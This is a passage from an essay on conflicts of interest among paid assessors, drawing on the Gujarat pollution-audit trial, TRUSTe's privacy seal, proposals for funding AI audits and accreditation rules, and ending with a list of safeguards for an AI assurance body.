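- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Each reading had a 20% chance of a recheck.
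- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

A plant could no longer dismiss an auditor over an unfavorable report, and an auditor who made up numbers now had a real chance of getting caught.

Under the old system, auditors' readings had clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the standard audits cited only 7%. Under the new system, the rate of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

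Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is perhaps the most important result, because it means that the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The trial does not show that client payment alone caused the false passes. The researchers introduced all four changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one, although they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Rechecks might have achieved most of the improvement even if plants had kept choosing and paying their auditors.

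The regulator was convinced enough to change its rules in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules required auditors to be assigned at random and their work to be checked. The regulator also moved to a fee set in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

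The results may not fully apply to AI. A false pass is harder to prove there, because two honest assessors can disagree about whether a bank's human oversight of an AI agent is adequate, whereas a second team can repeat a pollution reading a week or two later. On the other hand, the Gujarat plants had to buy an audit or face closure, and many seem to have wanted the cheapest one available. A company that volunteers for an assessment may want only the badge, but it may also want to find its own weaknesses.

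### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe is a closer match for the Institute. It began as a nonprofit, its seal was voluntary, and the websites that displayed the seal paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year.

Edelman compared about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its tests included signing up at each site with a fresh email address to count the spam that followed, and installing downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The study also looked at BBBOnLine, a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau.

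| Websites | Number | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who saw the seal and knew nothing else about the site should have trusted it a little less. The pattern remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type.

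Edelman's explanation is adverse selection: dubious sites have the most to gain from looking respectable, and lax checks let them in. The seal also seems to have got worse with time. None of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006. (Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.)

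TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe may have improved sites that were already worse than average. SiteAdvisor also marked sites down for practices that TRUSTe's privacy seal did not cover, such as sending large amounts of email. TRUSTe's enforcement is harder to defend. Edelman cites only two revoked certifications in ten years, and TRUSTe had not required a member to change anything in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003.

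BBBOnLine is the best evidence here that client payment need not ruin an assessment. It charged up to $7,000 a year, nearly as much as TRUSTe, but it vetted applicants in more detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on their own answers. This may have made the seal more reliable. Its members did slightly better than the average site, though with only three failures the difference was not statistically significant. The vetting was also slow, and it may have made the seal harder to sell. BBBOnLine had issued just 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

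In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to settle charges from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck its clients every year but had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and the FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March.

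TRUSTe (2014) replied that the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total and involved clients with multi-year agreements. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said the company had checked "the vast majority" of them every other year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

The FTC did not accuse TRUSTe of passing firms because they paid. Fear of losing clients is also an unlikely reason for the missed reviews, since these clients had already signed multi-year agreements. Skipping a review saves work, which can tempt an assessor no matter who pays. TRUSTe's nonprofit status didn't prevent the missed reviews, which started about two years before it became a for-profit company.

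### The debate over paying for AI audits

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined how to design a third-party audit system for AI governance. The NTIA, a US government agency, gave voluntary certification conditional support in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), saying it could help buyers if it was "sufficiently rigorous and independent".

Brundage and colleagues discuss payment in much more detail. They published their paper alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit co-founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, to promote independent audits of leading AI companies. Kahn (2026) reported the launch in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage describes AVERI as a think tank in *The Launch of AVERI*, so it does not sell audits itself.

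Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up "rubber stamping". A ban on fees that depend on the result would not be enough, because an auditor can still hope for repeat business. The researchers wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other payment models, such as funding from insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a common fund run by a regulator. Insurers are attractive because they lose money when someone underestimates a risk. But the researchers don't recommend any of these models yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

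Some of its authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, or at the AI Underwriting Company. All three organizations could benefit from more demand for audits or insurance. But the proposal also includes rules that would restrict auditors, which makes it look less self-serving.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that leading AI companies pay into a shared fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would bring the first contributors together. A shared fund would stop one company from threatening an assessor with the loss of a fee. It would achieve little if the same companies controlled the fund or could stop contributing after a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) believes outside assessments should complement companies' internal safety work, not replace it.

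These proposals are about companies that develop advanced AI, while the Institute mainly serves companies that use it, but the incentive problem is much the same. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that some US bills would make audits compulsory for leading developers. Compulsory audits could make the problem more serious, because they would include companies that do not want an audit, and those companies have the most reason to look for a lenient auditor. The paper also shows that an auditor with more data and computing power can test more thoroughly, so a company that controls those resources can limit an audit without changing the fee.

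### Do the usual restraints exist for AI?

The best reply to the critics is that most assurance already works this way. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, and manufacturers pay the laboratories that test their products. Accreditation, legal liability and reputation are supposed to keep these assessors honest. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States decided that auditors needed closer supervision. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still let companies pay their auditors, but it put the auditors under a nonprofit body that can investigate and fine them and decides which of them may audit public companies.

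Accreditation is the most developed of these restraints for AI. Accreditation bodies check certifiers against joint standards from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers of products, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of management systems. Both require a certifier to manage threats to its impartiality, including financial ones. In 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. A company can therefore already seek an accredited certificate for how it manages AI, but that certificate does not judge any individual AI agent. Brundage and colleagues are still proposing an accreditation programme for audits of leading AI developers.

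In *Demystifying the AI Assurance Landscape*, an article for the Institute, Gazula accepts that outside accreditation adds credibility but warns that it takes time and can stop a scheme from adapting quickly. This is a fair concern about detailed technical controls, which may need frequent changes. It is a weaker reason to avoid outside review of who pays the assessor, who makes the final decision and who handles appeals, since those arrangements should not change every few months.

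Accreditation or a licence does little if nobody checks the assessor's work. Clients still pay accredited certifiers, and Gujarat's auditors had licences from the regulator when they were filing false reports.

Legal liability is a weak check on paid assessors. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman suggested making such organisations liable for their worst mistakes, but noted that similar claims against financial auditors and rating agencies had produced mixed results. The law has also not settled what counts as reasonable care in AI, so it would be hard to prove that an AI assessor had fallen short.

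Reputation keeps assessors honest only if people find out about bad assessments. TRUSTe kept attracting clients for years even though, on Edelman's figures, sites with its seal were somewhat less trustworthy than sites without it. AI assessments may be even harder for outsiders to judge, because companies and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts, according to Brundage and colleagues. Evaluators have begun to address this through the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of governments, has also published guidance for third-party evaluators. So far, though, an AI assessor that passes a weak system has much less to fear than a financial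 auditor who approves false accounts.

### How Partnership on AI discloses its funding

Partnership on AI shows how much a nonprofit can disclose when it takes money from the industry it works on. Its *Transparency and Governance* names the technology companies that first funded it and lists philanthropic and corporate funders separately. Partnership on AI treats its main corporate funding as general support, which donors may not earmark for a project or give in exchange for services. Companies and nonprofits get equal numbers of board seats, and directors do not decide the findings of individual projects.

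Partnership on AI also posts its tax return on its website. Its Form 990 for 2024 shows $9,023,889 in revenue, of which $8,378,072, or 93%, came from contributions and grants.

Partnership on AI's rules have a gap, because every company that joins makes an annual contribution that is legally a gift but works rather like a membership fee. Partnership on AI also has an easier task than the Institute, because it convenes organisations rather than assessing them, so no company needs a pass from it. An assessor that charges for its work could not adopt the partnership's ban on payment for services, but it could name its funders and publish its tax return.

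### Safeguards for a paid assessor

1. **Separate payment from selection.** Clients can still cover the cost through a common fund, as long as someone else picks the assessor and sets the fee.
2. **Separate advice from assessment.** If an organisation helped a client design its safeguards, a different organisation should judge them.
3. **Get accredited under the ISO/IEC impartiality rules.** The accreditor should be able to suspend an assessor that breaks them.
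4. **Let outsiders recheck a random sample.** Gujarat's 20% rate worked alongside the other changes, but nobody knows what rate AI assessments would need.
5. **Publish the criteria and the results.** The results should include failure rates and withdrawn badges.
6. **Disclose the funders.** An assessor should say which of them it also assesses and roughly how much each one pays.
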